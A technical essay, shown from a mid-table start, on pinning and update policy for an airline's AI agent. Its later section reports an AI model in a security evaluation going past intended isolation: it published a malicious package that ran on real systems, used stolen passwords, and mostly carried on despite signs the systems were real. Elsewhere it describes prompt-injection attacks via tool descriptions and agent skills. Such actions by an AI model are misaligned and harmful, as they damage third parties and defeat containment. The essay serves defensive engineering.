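| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike's rule file, 2024 | 78 minutes | 2 hours | No |
| Old instructions in Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | 1 day | No |
| GPT-4o update in ChatGPT, April 2025 | About 5 days | 5 days | No |
| Anthropic's routing fault, 2025 | 30 days | A month | No |

These cases show that unreviewed changes can do great harm. They are weaker evidence for making customers wait for updates, because customers could not have held back any of these changes. Only people working for the suppliers could have prevented the damage.

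A customer that can delay updates should still accept corrections immediately. If an airline had been able to delay the GPT-4o update by two days, it would have had the bad version for three days instead of five, provided that it accepted the repair at once. If it had also delayed the repair by two days, it would still have had the bad version for five days, but two days later than everyone else.

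### How quickly people find malicious packages

Software packages provide the best evidence on s. Programmers install them from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and outsiders can often tell when a malicious version appeared and when the registry removed it. Many installation tools now offer a cooldown, a setting that ignores versions younger than a chosen age. The engineer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week.

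Attacks on popular packages are often much shorter. In September 2025 an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into revealing a password and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The attack lasted about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

In March 2026 attackers took over the account of a maintainer of axios, another widely used npm package, and published versions with a hidden dependency that gave them remote control of victims' machines. A security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs said those versions were live for three hours. The same month, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call models from many providers. Schneider reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that the code collected passwords and keys, and that the versions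 were gone within hours. An airline that used LiteLLM to reach its model could have lost its provider keys if it installed new versions automatically. With a one-day cooldown, it would have avoided all three attacks.

Less popular malicious packages can go unnoticed for years. *CHASE* (2026) cites a PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials from March 2021 until researchers discovered it in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads. A 2020 study by Ohm and colleagues found that registries took 209 days on average to remove a malicious package. These figures are compatible with the short ones because a few packages that survive for years can raise the average to months even if most are removed within a day, and lists of famous attacks leave out the obscure ones. In *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, daniakash reviewed 21 incidents chosen because developers were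 likely to have heard of them, and warns that the review is not a controlled study.

So s probably rises steeply on the first day for popular packages and slowly for obscure ones. GitHub chose three days as the new default cooldown for Dependabot, its tool for proposing package updates. Programmers who set their own cooldown usually wait longer. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, before the new default, 135 had adopted a cooldown, and 64.3% of their general delays were seven days.

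That number probably came from the default settings of checking tools rather than a calculation of harm. Of the 75 adoptions that Tanaka and colleagues attributed to security alone, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checking tool. Nesbitt notes that one such tool, zizmor, flags any cooldown shorter than seven days by default. Similarly, some sites adopted HPKP to get a better grade from Helme's scanner.

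### What a cooldown misses

Some attackers replace the code behind an existing version name instead of publishing a new version. They did this by "force-pushing" versions in the attack on the security scanner Trivy, which Schneider calls the suspected root cause of the LiteLLM compromise. A cooldown can miss the replacement because the version name may already be old enough. For components hosted on GitHub, Dependabot measures age from the date of the underlying code change, so a change prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check. A hash pin would have rejected the replaced code immediately.

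Attackers can also write code that stays inactive until the cooldown ends. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against such code, or against a maintainer who sabotages their own package. A valid signature doesn't prove that a package is safe, either. ReversingLabs reports that malicious packages in an attack on TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools, carried genuine cryptographic records of their origin.

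Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting works only because other people install first, get hacked and raise the alarm. If that were the only reason, s would fall as more people waited, and GitHub's new default would weaken the protection it was meant to provide. But security companies and researchers also scan new packages without waiting for victims. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a scanner that takes about 34 seconds per package and found 219 malicious ones, all of which PyPI then removed. Those packages had 39,420 downloads over three months, so both the existing scanners and the people who installed them had missed the malware.

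The same work found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, the copies of PyPI that other organisations run. A company that installs from a mirror may therefore wait a week and still receive a package that PyPI has removed.

Cooldown tools differ in how they handle urgent fixes. Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait. Bundler, an installer for the Ruby language, lets the user set the wait to zero for one command. Hex, which serves the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically if the installed version has a published security warning or is marked as retired. A warning from a third party is harder for an attacker to fake than a label on the new release. But the owner of a Hex package can retire a version, so an attacker who controls the owner's account might be able to lift the wait on a malicious release by retiring the installed version.

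A cooldown also has to cover programmers' laptops and build servers. In the sample for *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% of the malicious packages ran their code during installation. StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks, points out that a bad package has already run on one of these machines and stolen credentials by the time it reaches the live service. If the airline applies its cooldown only to the servers that answer passengers, the cooldown comes too late to prevent that theft.

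### Why pinning direct dependencies gives limited protection

An airline could try to avoid malicious updates by pinning every package named in its own code, but each package's authors choose the versions of the other packages it depends on. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, measured how much this kind of pinning helps. For each of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects from GitHub, they made a second copy of its package list with all direct dependencies pinned. They then used npm to work out what each copy would have installed on five dates over a year.

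| Average per project | Original | Direct dependencies pinned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependencies open to automatic updates | 432 | 428 |
| Automatic updates | 30 | 25 |
| Packages with known flaws | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |

Pinning barely reduced the number of entry points for malicious updates, and it left projects with more known flaws. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones. The researchers' statistical model implies that pinning removes about 9% of the entry points in a project of that size. In projects with more than 498 dependencies, pinning adds more entry points than it removes, and 26% of the GitHub projects were that large.

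That last result comes from how npm handles version conflicts. If the airline's program and one of its packages both use a date library, npm looks for one version that works for both. If the airline pins an old version that the other package can't use, npm installs a second copy for that package, along with anything else that copy depends on. Other registries mostly don't allow two copies, so pinning there would do little good but would not backfire this way. He and colleagues also assumed that nobody updated the pinned packages during the year, which overstates the harm for a team that does.

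They advise using a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, direct and indirect. In the study, 44% of the GitHub projects kept one with their code. A lock file stops all automatic updates until someone generates a new one, and a cooldown can keep very new versions out of the new file.

The title *Pinning Is Futile* therefore applies to partial pins, while full pins can be easy and effective. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack through skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. In January 2026, researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated the attack with a harmless script that named a package but no version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious version did not yet exist. Once the attacker published it, the next run of the script would install it, even though the skill's files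 had not changed. Pinning the version would have blocked the attack with almost no effort.

### Terms without data for AI

For packages, an operator can make rough estimates. *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026) covers more than 400 attacks and other incidents from January to late July 2026, about two a day across all registries. The airline could compare such a list with its own lock file to estimate B. For models, prompts, filters and tool definitions, nobody has measured any of the five terms.

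OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it had to withdraw one update in that time. This is the nearest thing to a rate of bad changes, but one model at one company is a very small sample. There is no figure for s, because no registry records when suppliers introduce and withdraw bad prompts or tool descriptions. Anthropic's month-long fault suggests that people can take much longer to find a small change in behaviour than a stolen password.

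Some parts may need urgent fixes far more often than the six times a year in the example. Sangfor's 15 new threats in about two months amount to 90 a year. If each day without one of those fixes did as much harm as in the example, waiting would stop being worthwhile after about six hours. The published times from patch to attack show how soon an unpatched operator is in danger, but not how much harm each day of delay does. The harm from a bad update is no easier to measure, since nobody has a figure for what the flattering GPT-4o did to its users.

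An operator would struggle to collect these numbers alone. Chishti and colleagues, who proposed compatibility gates, list three unsolved problems: how many times to run each test, how to know that a set of prompts covers what matters, and how to tell a change in the model from ordinary randomness in its output. Without answers, an airline can't reliably count the bad changes it has received.

### Staged rollout with automatic rollback

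A supplier or operator can limit harm without knowing most of these terms by giving each change to a few users first. CrowdStrike adopted this method for its rule files after the 2024 crash. A new file goes first to a small test group, called a canary. If nothing goes wrong there, it goes to successively larger groups, called rings, with a pause at each to collect data. If a problem appears, CrowdStrike restores the previous file. With automatic rollback, a program restores the old version when error rates or other measurements cross preset limits, without waiting for a person to decide.

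The airline could release a new filter to 1% of conversations for two hours, 10% for the next six, half for the next sixteen, and then all of them. A fix would reach everyone within a day, and the average passenger would wait

0.09 × 2 + 0.40 × 8 + 0.50 × 24 ≈ 15.4 hours

or 0.64 days. In the invented example, this costs 6 × 0.64 × 5 ≈ 19 a year. If the airline's measurements expose 60% of bad changes before the second stage ends, each of those reaches at most a tenth of the passengers and does at most about 10 in harm instead of 100. The airline saves 2 × 0.6 × 90 = 108, for a net gain of 89. The best single wait gained 50.

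Staging works best for faults that are immediate and obvious. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Detecting subtle faults takes more data than a small stage provides. If the airline handles 10,000 relevant conversations a day, the first two stages yield about 260, fewer than the 430 or so it needs to notice a doubling of wrongful refusals. It would probably extend the update to half its passengers before it could detect the problem.

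To catch a fault in a limited rollout, the measurements also have to cover it. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, and those users liked it, so an automatic rule based on their ratings would have approved the rollout. Anthropic's routing error affected only a small share of requests for more than three weeks, much as a canary release would, but nobody recognised it from the data.

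Rollback can't undo everything. If the airline rolled back an agent, it would still have to deal with any bookings the new version had wrongly cancelled. A malicious package can steal a key from just one machine, and the attacker still has the key after the company restores the old version. A cooldown is the better defence against such attacks because nobody at the company runs the code during the wait.

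Staging a change requires running the old and new versions at the same time, so the airline can stage only the changes it controls, such as a new prompt or a move from one snapshot to another. It depends on the provider to stage changes to the serving layer. CrowdStrike now also lets customers choose when and where they receive new rule files, so an airline can send them to its office laptops first and its check-in desks later.

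## How strictly to pin models, policies, tools and allowlists

The airline cannot pin every part of its agent in the same way. It cannot pin the provider's serving layer at all, and strictly pinning a filter that needs frequent updates would do more harm than good. For each part, the airline has to know who can change it, how soon fixes must arrive, what the program should do when a check fails, and who can override the result.

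### When a hosted snapshot shuts down

The provider controls a hosted model, so naming a snapshot can delay a change of model but not prevent it. On 11 December 2026 OpenAI will stop accepting requests for gpt-5-2025-08-07 through its standard interface. If the airline still uses that snapshot, its program will from then on get an error instead of a reply to every passenger message. If the program treats the error as temporary, it will keep retrying a request that can never succeed.

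Switching to the alias won't help, because OpenAI is retiring it on the same day. Customers could not always tell this from OpenAI's list of retirements. In August the list named only the dated snapshots, and in *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after the snapshot behind it was retired.

Services built on OpenAI's models stop too. *OpenAI*, a help page from the automation service Make, warned that automations using either of two other GPT-5 models would stop running after 10 August 2026 unless their owners chose a new model.

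Google has handled the retirement of gemini-2.5-flash differently. From 1 December, requests for it go automatically to gemini-3.5-flash-lite at the newer model's price, according to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026), a Japanese list of retirement dates. A redirect keeps the agent running, but on a model the airline may never have tested. That might be acceptable for an agent that only answers questions about luggage, but for one that pays refunds, an error is safer, provided a fallback is ready.

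### Why a tested successor serves as a backup pin

The airline can prepare by choosing and testing the next model while the current one still works. The next model then serves as a backup pin does in HPKP, giving the program a second value to accept when the first one fails.

The backup has to include the successor snapshot's name, a prompt and settings that work with it, and the test results. The name alone is not enough because a new model may need different settings. For example, OpenAI's replacement for gpt-5-pro is gpt-6.1-sol with its reasoning mode set to "pro", used through one particular interface. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare the outputs, latency and cost before they switch.

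The provider's recommended replacement is only a starting point for these tests. In *Deprecation notice*, another forum thread, a developer reported that the documented replacement for a web-search model was ineffective and named a different one. OpenAI also changed its recommended successor to gpt-5-2025-08-07 once before August. The forum thread about aliases quotes an early list with gpt-5.5 as the successor.

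A backup model can be retired soon after the model it replaces. In August OpenAI recommended gpt-image-2 to customers of gpt-image-1, which was due to shut down on 23 October. By November OpenAI had scheduled gpt-image-2 to shut down on 10 February 2027, 110 days after gpt-image-1. Before switching to a successor, the airline should check that model's retirement date and start testing its replacement.

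When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own examples. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. If the airline had a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 and waited until it shut down on 14 January, it could no longer train a replacement there.

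When the snapshot permanently stops working, the program should switch to the tested successor automatically. If the successor also fails, the program should pass conversations to staff. The engineer on call can choose between the two tested models, but should not be able to select an untested third, even to end an outage. The airline could send 1% of its conversations to the successor throughout the year to check that the switch works. A successor from a different provider would also help in an outage or a sudden withdrawal for safety reasons, when OpenAI's usual notice periods don't apply, but the airline would have to maintain prompts and tests for two companies' models.

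### Weights that the operator holds

An airline that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines can pin the exact file by its hash and keep it indefinitely, because no provider can retire it. New weights arrive only when the airline's own staff install them, so an unexpected hash means damage, a mistake or an attack. The program should refuse to load the file and keep using the copy already running. The airline has little reason to let anyone override this, because staff who want different weights can test them and store a new hash.

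In exchange, the airline has to do the provider's repair work, which means learning about new jailbreaks, obtaining better filters and installing them. It can safely pin the weights for a year only if it updates the filter around them much more often.

### Signed policies and minimum versions

The airline's staff write the system prompt and the permission rules, so the airline decides what changes and how quickly. It mainly has to prevent unreviewed edits, like the one to Grok's prompt, and the return of old, weaker rules. Each policy file can carry a version number and the signatures of two reviewers. The program accepts a file only if both signatures are valid and the version is at least as high as the current one. The version check stops rollback attacks, which The Update Framework also guards against.

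Windows has a strict form of this system for policies that control which programs a computer can run. Microsoft's *Use signed policies to protect App Control for Business against tampering* explains that a signed policy must name the certificates whose holders can sign its updates. The computer fails to start if an administrator replaces the policy with a lower-numbered version or forgets to name any certificate for updates. Without a named certificate, nobody can change or disable the policy in the normal way either.

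Microsoft designed these policies to resist malware that has already gained an administrator's powers, which explains the harsh response. If the airline's program receives an older policy, it can usually respond more mildly by ignoring the file, keeping the current rules and alerting an engineer.

Microsoft recommends deploying an unsigned version of the policy first to find mistakes, and restarting the test computers at least twice, because the protection begins only after the first restart. During testing, administrators can also turn on an option that lets Windows start even if the policy blocks a driver it needs to do so. In that case, Windows only records what the policy would have blocked. This means the policy fails open, but the administrator still has a working computer on which to correct it.

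A minimum version makes rollback harder. If version 15 of the airline's rules blocks ordinary refunds, the staff cannot reinstall version 14. They have to republish the old text as version 16 and get it signed, so they should have that file ready before each release.

The program that enforces a policy can also need a minimum version. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)*, part of the manual for an AI coding tool, describes a setting that lets administrators set the lowest version that can start, so that every user has the security fixes the policy depends on. According to Anthropic, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.251 applied, without asking the user, certain settings that weaken the sandbox. Later versions ask first, so the same settings file gave users less protection on an older version.

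A policy's delivery method also limits how quickly it takes effect. Claude Code checks for new central rules at startup and then once an hour, so a running session may follow the old rules for up to an hour after an urgent change. The central rules also apply to all of an organisation's users at once, so the organisation can't use this method to try them on a small group first.

### Emergency changes that only tighten permissions

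During an attack, the airline may not have time to wait for two reviewers. It could let one engineer make an emergency change, on condition that the change only removes permissions. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the program accepts a new policy P′ without further approval only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so every call that the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. A change from "refunds up to 200 euros" to "refunds up to 500 euros, for delayed flights only" might reduce the number of refunds, but it fails this test because it permits some refunds that the old rule did not.

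*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to an agent's permissions during a single task. A language model writes the first list of permitted calls from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the old and new lists. Changes that only narrow the list take effect automatically, and any expansion needs approval.

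Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails, web pages and files an agent reads. Without a defence, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. With Progent, 1.0% did, even when the system approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the first list and each expansion, none succeeded. Freezing the first list for the whole task led to more successful attacks and fewer completed tasks than automatic approval. This is evidence against strictly pinning a policy that a model wrote before seeing most of the task.

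Only 6% of the updates needed a person's approval. The other 94% include updates that left the list unchanged, so the figure doesn't measure how often real changes would need approval. The agents also ran mostly on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

The rule has a weakness, because removing a permission can also do harm. An engineer who blocks the cancellation tool during a storm may leave thousands of passengers unable to change their plans. Shi and colleagues found that a defence that removes whole tools before a task starts completed fewer tasks and stopped fewer attacks than their own system, which sets rules on a tool's inputs. If attackers are abusing refunds, a limit of 50 euros is therefore a better emergency rule than a ban on the refund tool.

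Tightening restrictions can even make the agent less safe. Suppose the agent pays a refund unless a fraud check flags it. If an engineer blocks the fraud check, the agent is permitted fewer calls, but every fraudulent refund now goes through. In a milder example, Claude Code applies some central settings without the user's approval if they only reduce what leaves the machine, such as turning off error reports. That protects privacy but removes information that someone could have used to notice a fault.

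The airline can reduce these risks by listing the functions that no emergency change can remove. If K is the set of calls those functions need, the condition becomes

K ⊆ A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

For the airline, K should include passing a conversation to staff, checking a passenger's identity, running the fraud check, writing to the log and fetching new policies. Someone who stole the emergency key could still block refunds and cancellations, but could not grant new permissions or cut passengers off from staff.

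Two reviewers should confirm or remove the emergency rule within a day. If they miss the deadline, the rule should stay in force and an alarm should repeat until someone acts. Letting the rule expire would be less safe, because the protection would end without anyone deciding to end it, as happened when Firefox's pins expired.

Passengers sometimes need to approve actions too, and their approval must have limits. *Trident* (2026) proposes a root policy that an administrator writes before deployment and that neither the agent nor the user can change. The root policy must cover every possible task, so it is too broad to use alone, and a model also writes a narrower ceiling for the current task. An approved call can go beyond this ceiling, but never beyond the root policy. A passenger could therefore confirm an unexpected change to their own booking, but not approve a refund above the airline's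 limit.

### Rules by hash and rules by publisher

System administrators have long had to choose between pinning exact content and trusting a supplier when they write application allowlists, which let a computer run only approved programs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives advice on these allowlists in its *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015).

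Hash rules and publisher rules work like the hash and signature pins of an AI deployment, and both can let old flaws back in. After a patch, someone has to delete the old hash as well as add the new one, or the computer will still accept the flawed version. A publisher rule accepts whatever a trusted supplier has signed, including old versions with known flaws and programs the airline never wanted.

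Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* describes a rule between these two that specifies the publisher, the file and a minimum version.

| Rule | What it accepts | When a fix can run | Old flawed versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | One exact file | After someone adds its hash | Accepted until someone deletes the hash |
| Publisher | Anything the supplier signs | At once | Accepted |
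| Publisher, file name and minimum version | One program, from a set version upwards | At once | Blocked below the minimum |

Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules* recommends publisher rules where possible, because they keep working when a program changes. In an example from Microsoft's WDAC guide, an administrator trusts hardware and antivirus companies by publisher, and uses a hash for an unsigned in-house program that rarely changes.

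NIST advises combining both methods for a patched program. The administrator checks the supplier's signature on the patch and then adds the patch's hash to the list. The signature shows where the file came from, and the hash allows only that exact file. Many products can automatically add to the list any file installed by a "trusted updater" that the administrator has named, such as the company's patch-management software. This saves time, but an attacker who controls the updater can add any file to the list.

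Publisher rules also need maintenance. Six Microsoft certificates, each valid for 15 years, have issued most of the certificates that sign Windows components. They began to expire in July 2025, and Microsoft's *Windows support for the Application Control for Business new CA handling logic* (2025) explains how Windows was changed to handle rules that name them.

Hashes are a better choice than publisher rules for tool definitions. A definition is usually short enough for a person to read, and every rewording changes the model's input. A publisher rule would accept a malicious rewording if an attacker had taken over the supplier's systems. If a definition doesn't match its pinned hash, the program should withhold the tool until the tool's owner at the airline and a security reviewer approve the new text. Neither the agent nor a passenger should be able to override this.

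The minimum-version rule suits a security filter that the airline runs itself, because the supplier may release several updates a month and nobody can review a filter by reading it. Software packages fall in between. A lock file with hashes keeps out unreviewed versions, and staff can use NIST's procedure to let in an urgent fix the same day. If a new package fails its check, the program should reject it and keep using the version it has.

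Windows applies rules that block a file before rules that allow it. An operator who uses the same order can block a single bad release immediately without changing the general rule for its supplier. Sedgewick and colleagues also suggest that an allowlisting product may be unsuitable if administrators have to disable it to install security updates, and the airline could apply the same test to all its pins.

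### How an allowlist can block its own update server

The airline's staff control the network allowlist, and they may need to remove a hijacked address within minutes. But a careless removal can lock the machines out of their own repairs, as in this example:

1. Each machine fetches a signed allowlist every hour from the airline's update server.
2. An engineer tidies the list and removes an address that nobody seems to use. It belongs to the update server.
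3. The machines accept the new list, version 31. Its signature is valid, its number is higher than the last one, and it permits fewer destinations, so it would even pass as an emergency tightening.
4. An hour later the machines try to fetch the next list and block their own request. The engineer has published version 32 with the address restored, but it can't reach them.

HPKP had the same flaw, because a browser checked its stored pins before it could receive corrected ones. If the airline has also set its program to stop when it can't get fresh rules, the agent will be offline within the hour. A company can create this combination with Claude Code by requiring fresh settings at startup and leaving api.anthropic.com off its firewall's allowlist.

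Claude Code has two protections against related failures. Its sign-in commands work even when the program refuses to start without fresh rules, so a user whose expired login caused the problem can sign in again. The program also applies most of its stored policy immediately, but holds back proxy addresses, certificates and login details until the server has confirmed them, because a wrong value there could divert or break the request that would correct it.

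The airline can keep the update server's address in a separate rule that ordinary edits don't change, and include that address in K. It can also test each new list. For example, the program uses version 31 for ten minutes and tries to fetch a file from the update server. If the fetch fails, the program goes back to version 30. It must not raise its minimum version to 31 until the test succeeds, or it would reject version 30.

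### Checking that a restriction is real

An allowlist works only if the network enforces it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

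Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems.

Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection until late July 2026, when Anthropic searched its records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Anthropic later found that one of the incidents dated from January. It thinks that checking every path to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped. It adds in its September assessment that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

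The false statement in the prompt may have made matters worse. The models often mistook real systems for part of the simulation, and Anthropic wrote in July that they might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them they had internet access. By September Anthropic had become more critical of the models. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An accurate prompt is therefore better than a false one, but operators shouldn't rely on either to contain an agent.

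The airline can test its own allowlist. Before the agent starts, and every hour afterwards, a small program on the same machine should try to connect to the booking server, the update server and an outside address that is not on the list. The first two connections should succeed and the third should fail. The third matters most, because Anthropic's test machines would have passed any check that tested only whether allowed connections worked. The program should try the forbidden connection by each route the agent could use, such as a direct connection and the company's web proxy. If it ever succeeds, the agent should stop using its tools until an engineer has found out why.

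An allowlist entry can also permit more than its author meant. Many build servers need PyPI to install packages, and a rule that allows the whole site might also allow uploads. The airline could have its build servers download packages from an internal copy of PyPI, so no machine running the agent needs to reach the site itself.

### One configuration for the airline's agent

Here is one way to set up the customer-service agent. The time limits are judgements, not measured values.

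| Part | Pin | How soon a fix goes in | If a check fails | Who can override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Named snapshot and a tested successor | Weeks, or at once if the provider withdraws the snapshot | Switch to the successor | Engineer on call, between the two tested models |
| Provider's serving layer | None, but hourly probes and a monthly replay of old conversations | When the provider acts | Alert staff, and use reduced mode if a replay shows harm | Duty manager |
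| Airline's own filter | Supplier's signature and a minimum version | Within a day, in stages | Keep the old filter and alert staff | Engineer on call |
| Prompt and permission rules | Signatures from two of three reviewers and a minimum version | Minutes for a tightening, otherwise the same day | Keep the current rules | Nobody |
| Tool definitions | Hash of the whole definition | After review | Withhold the tool | Tool's owner with a security reviewer |
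| Packages | Hashes in a lock file | The same day if urgent, otherwise after three days | Keep the installed version | Two engineers |
| Network allowlist | Signed like the rules, with the update server in a fixed rule | Minutes to remove an address, the same day to add one | Block the connection | Nobody |

In reduced mode, the agent answers general questions and looks up bookings, but passes cancellations, changes and refunds to staff. Suppose the airline has 10,000 conversations a day, 1,500 of them involve one of these requests, and staff spend eight minutes on each conversation they handle. Reduced mode then creates 200 hours of staff work a day, or 25 eight-hour shifts. Switching the agent off would create 1,333 hours, or 167 shifts. Reduced mode is useful only if the airline can find those 25 people at short notice.

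The update server also signs a daily message confirming which rules are current. If the program gets no such message for seven days, it goes into reduced mode. Chrome stops enforcing pins that are too old, but the airline's program should keep its old rules, because without them the agent could pay any refund.

#### A malicious tool change

Attackers take over the booking company's server and add an instruction to the description of the find_booking tool, telling the model to include the passenger's passport number in every search. The airline's program reloads the tool definitions every minute, so it soon detects the changed hash and withholds the tool from the model.

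The hash of cancel_booking still matches, but it runs on the same server as the changed tool, and the attackers may have changed the code behind it. The program therefore blocks every tool on that server that can alter a booking. This is stricter than Trail of Bits' program, which blocks only the changed tool. Stopping is safer for these tools because restoring the old description would not bring back a cancelled seat. The agent can still explain the luggage rules, and it passes questions about individual bookings to the night staff.

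Most mismatches have innocent causes, so a spelling correction will sometimes make extra work for the night staff until an on-call reviewer approves it.

#### An urgent classifier fix

A new jailbreak gets agents to approve refunds they should refuse. The provider updates its safety classifier, and the airline gets the fix at once despite its pinned snapshot. The airline's staff replay a few hundred old refund conversations to see whether the new classifier also blocks legitimate requests.

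The airline's own filter also needs an update. Its supplier releases version 5.3, which has the right signature and is above the airline's minimum of 5.0. The program tests it on a fixed set of conversations and then releases it in stages over a day. Meanwhile, the engineer on call signs an emergency rule that sends all refunds above 50 euros to staff. Switching off the agent would turn away thousands of passengers because of an attack on one function, and leaving it alone would keep paying the attackers. The rule avoids both problems, except for some fraud below 50 euros.

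The airline waits a week before it raises its minimum version to 5.3, because the staff may need to go back to 5.2 if the new filter blocks honest customers. They could republish their own old rules under a higher number, but they can't renumber a file that the supplier has signed.

#### A lost signing key

One of the three reviewers loses the device that holds their signing key. The other two can still sign new rules, so they sign a list that replaces the lost key, and passengers notice nothing. If the airline had used a single key and lost it, the agent would have kept running under its last rules for seven days and then switched to reduced mode. The on-call engineer could still have tightened permissions with the emergency key, but nobody could have approved loosening a faulty rule.

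A stolen key is more urgent than a lost one. A thief with one reviewer's key can't sign new rules alone, so the agent can keep working while the other two reviewers replace the key. A thief with two keys can sign rules that allow any refund, and the program will accept those rules. The staff then have to switch off all the agent's tools at once, including those that only read records, because the thief could also have added a new destination for the data. Before turning the tools back on, the engineers install a new list of keys on each server by hand and check every rule signed since the theft. They can do this in an afternoon because the servers belong to the airline, whereas Smashing Magazine had no such access to its readers' browsers.
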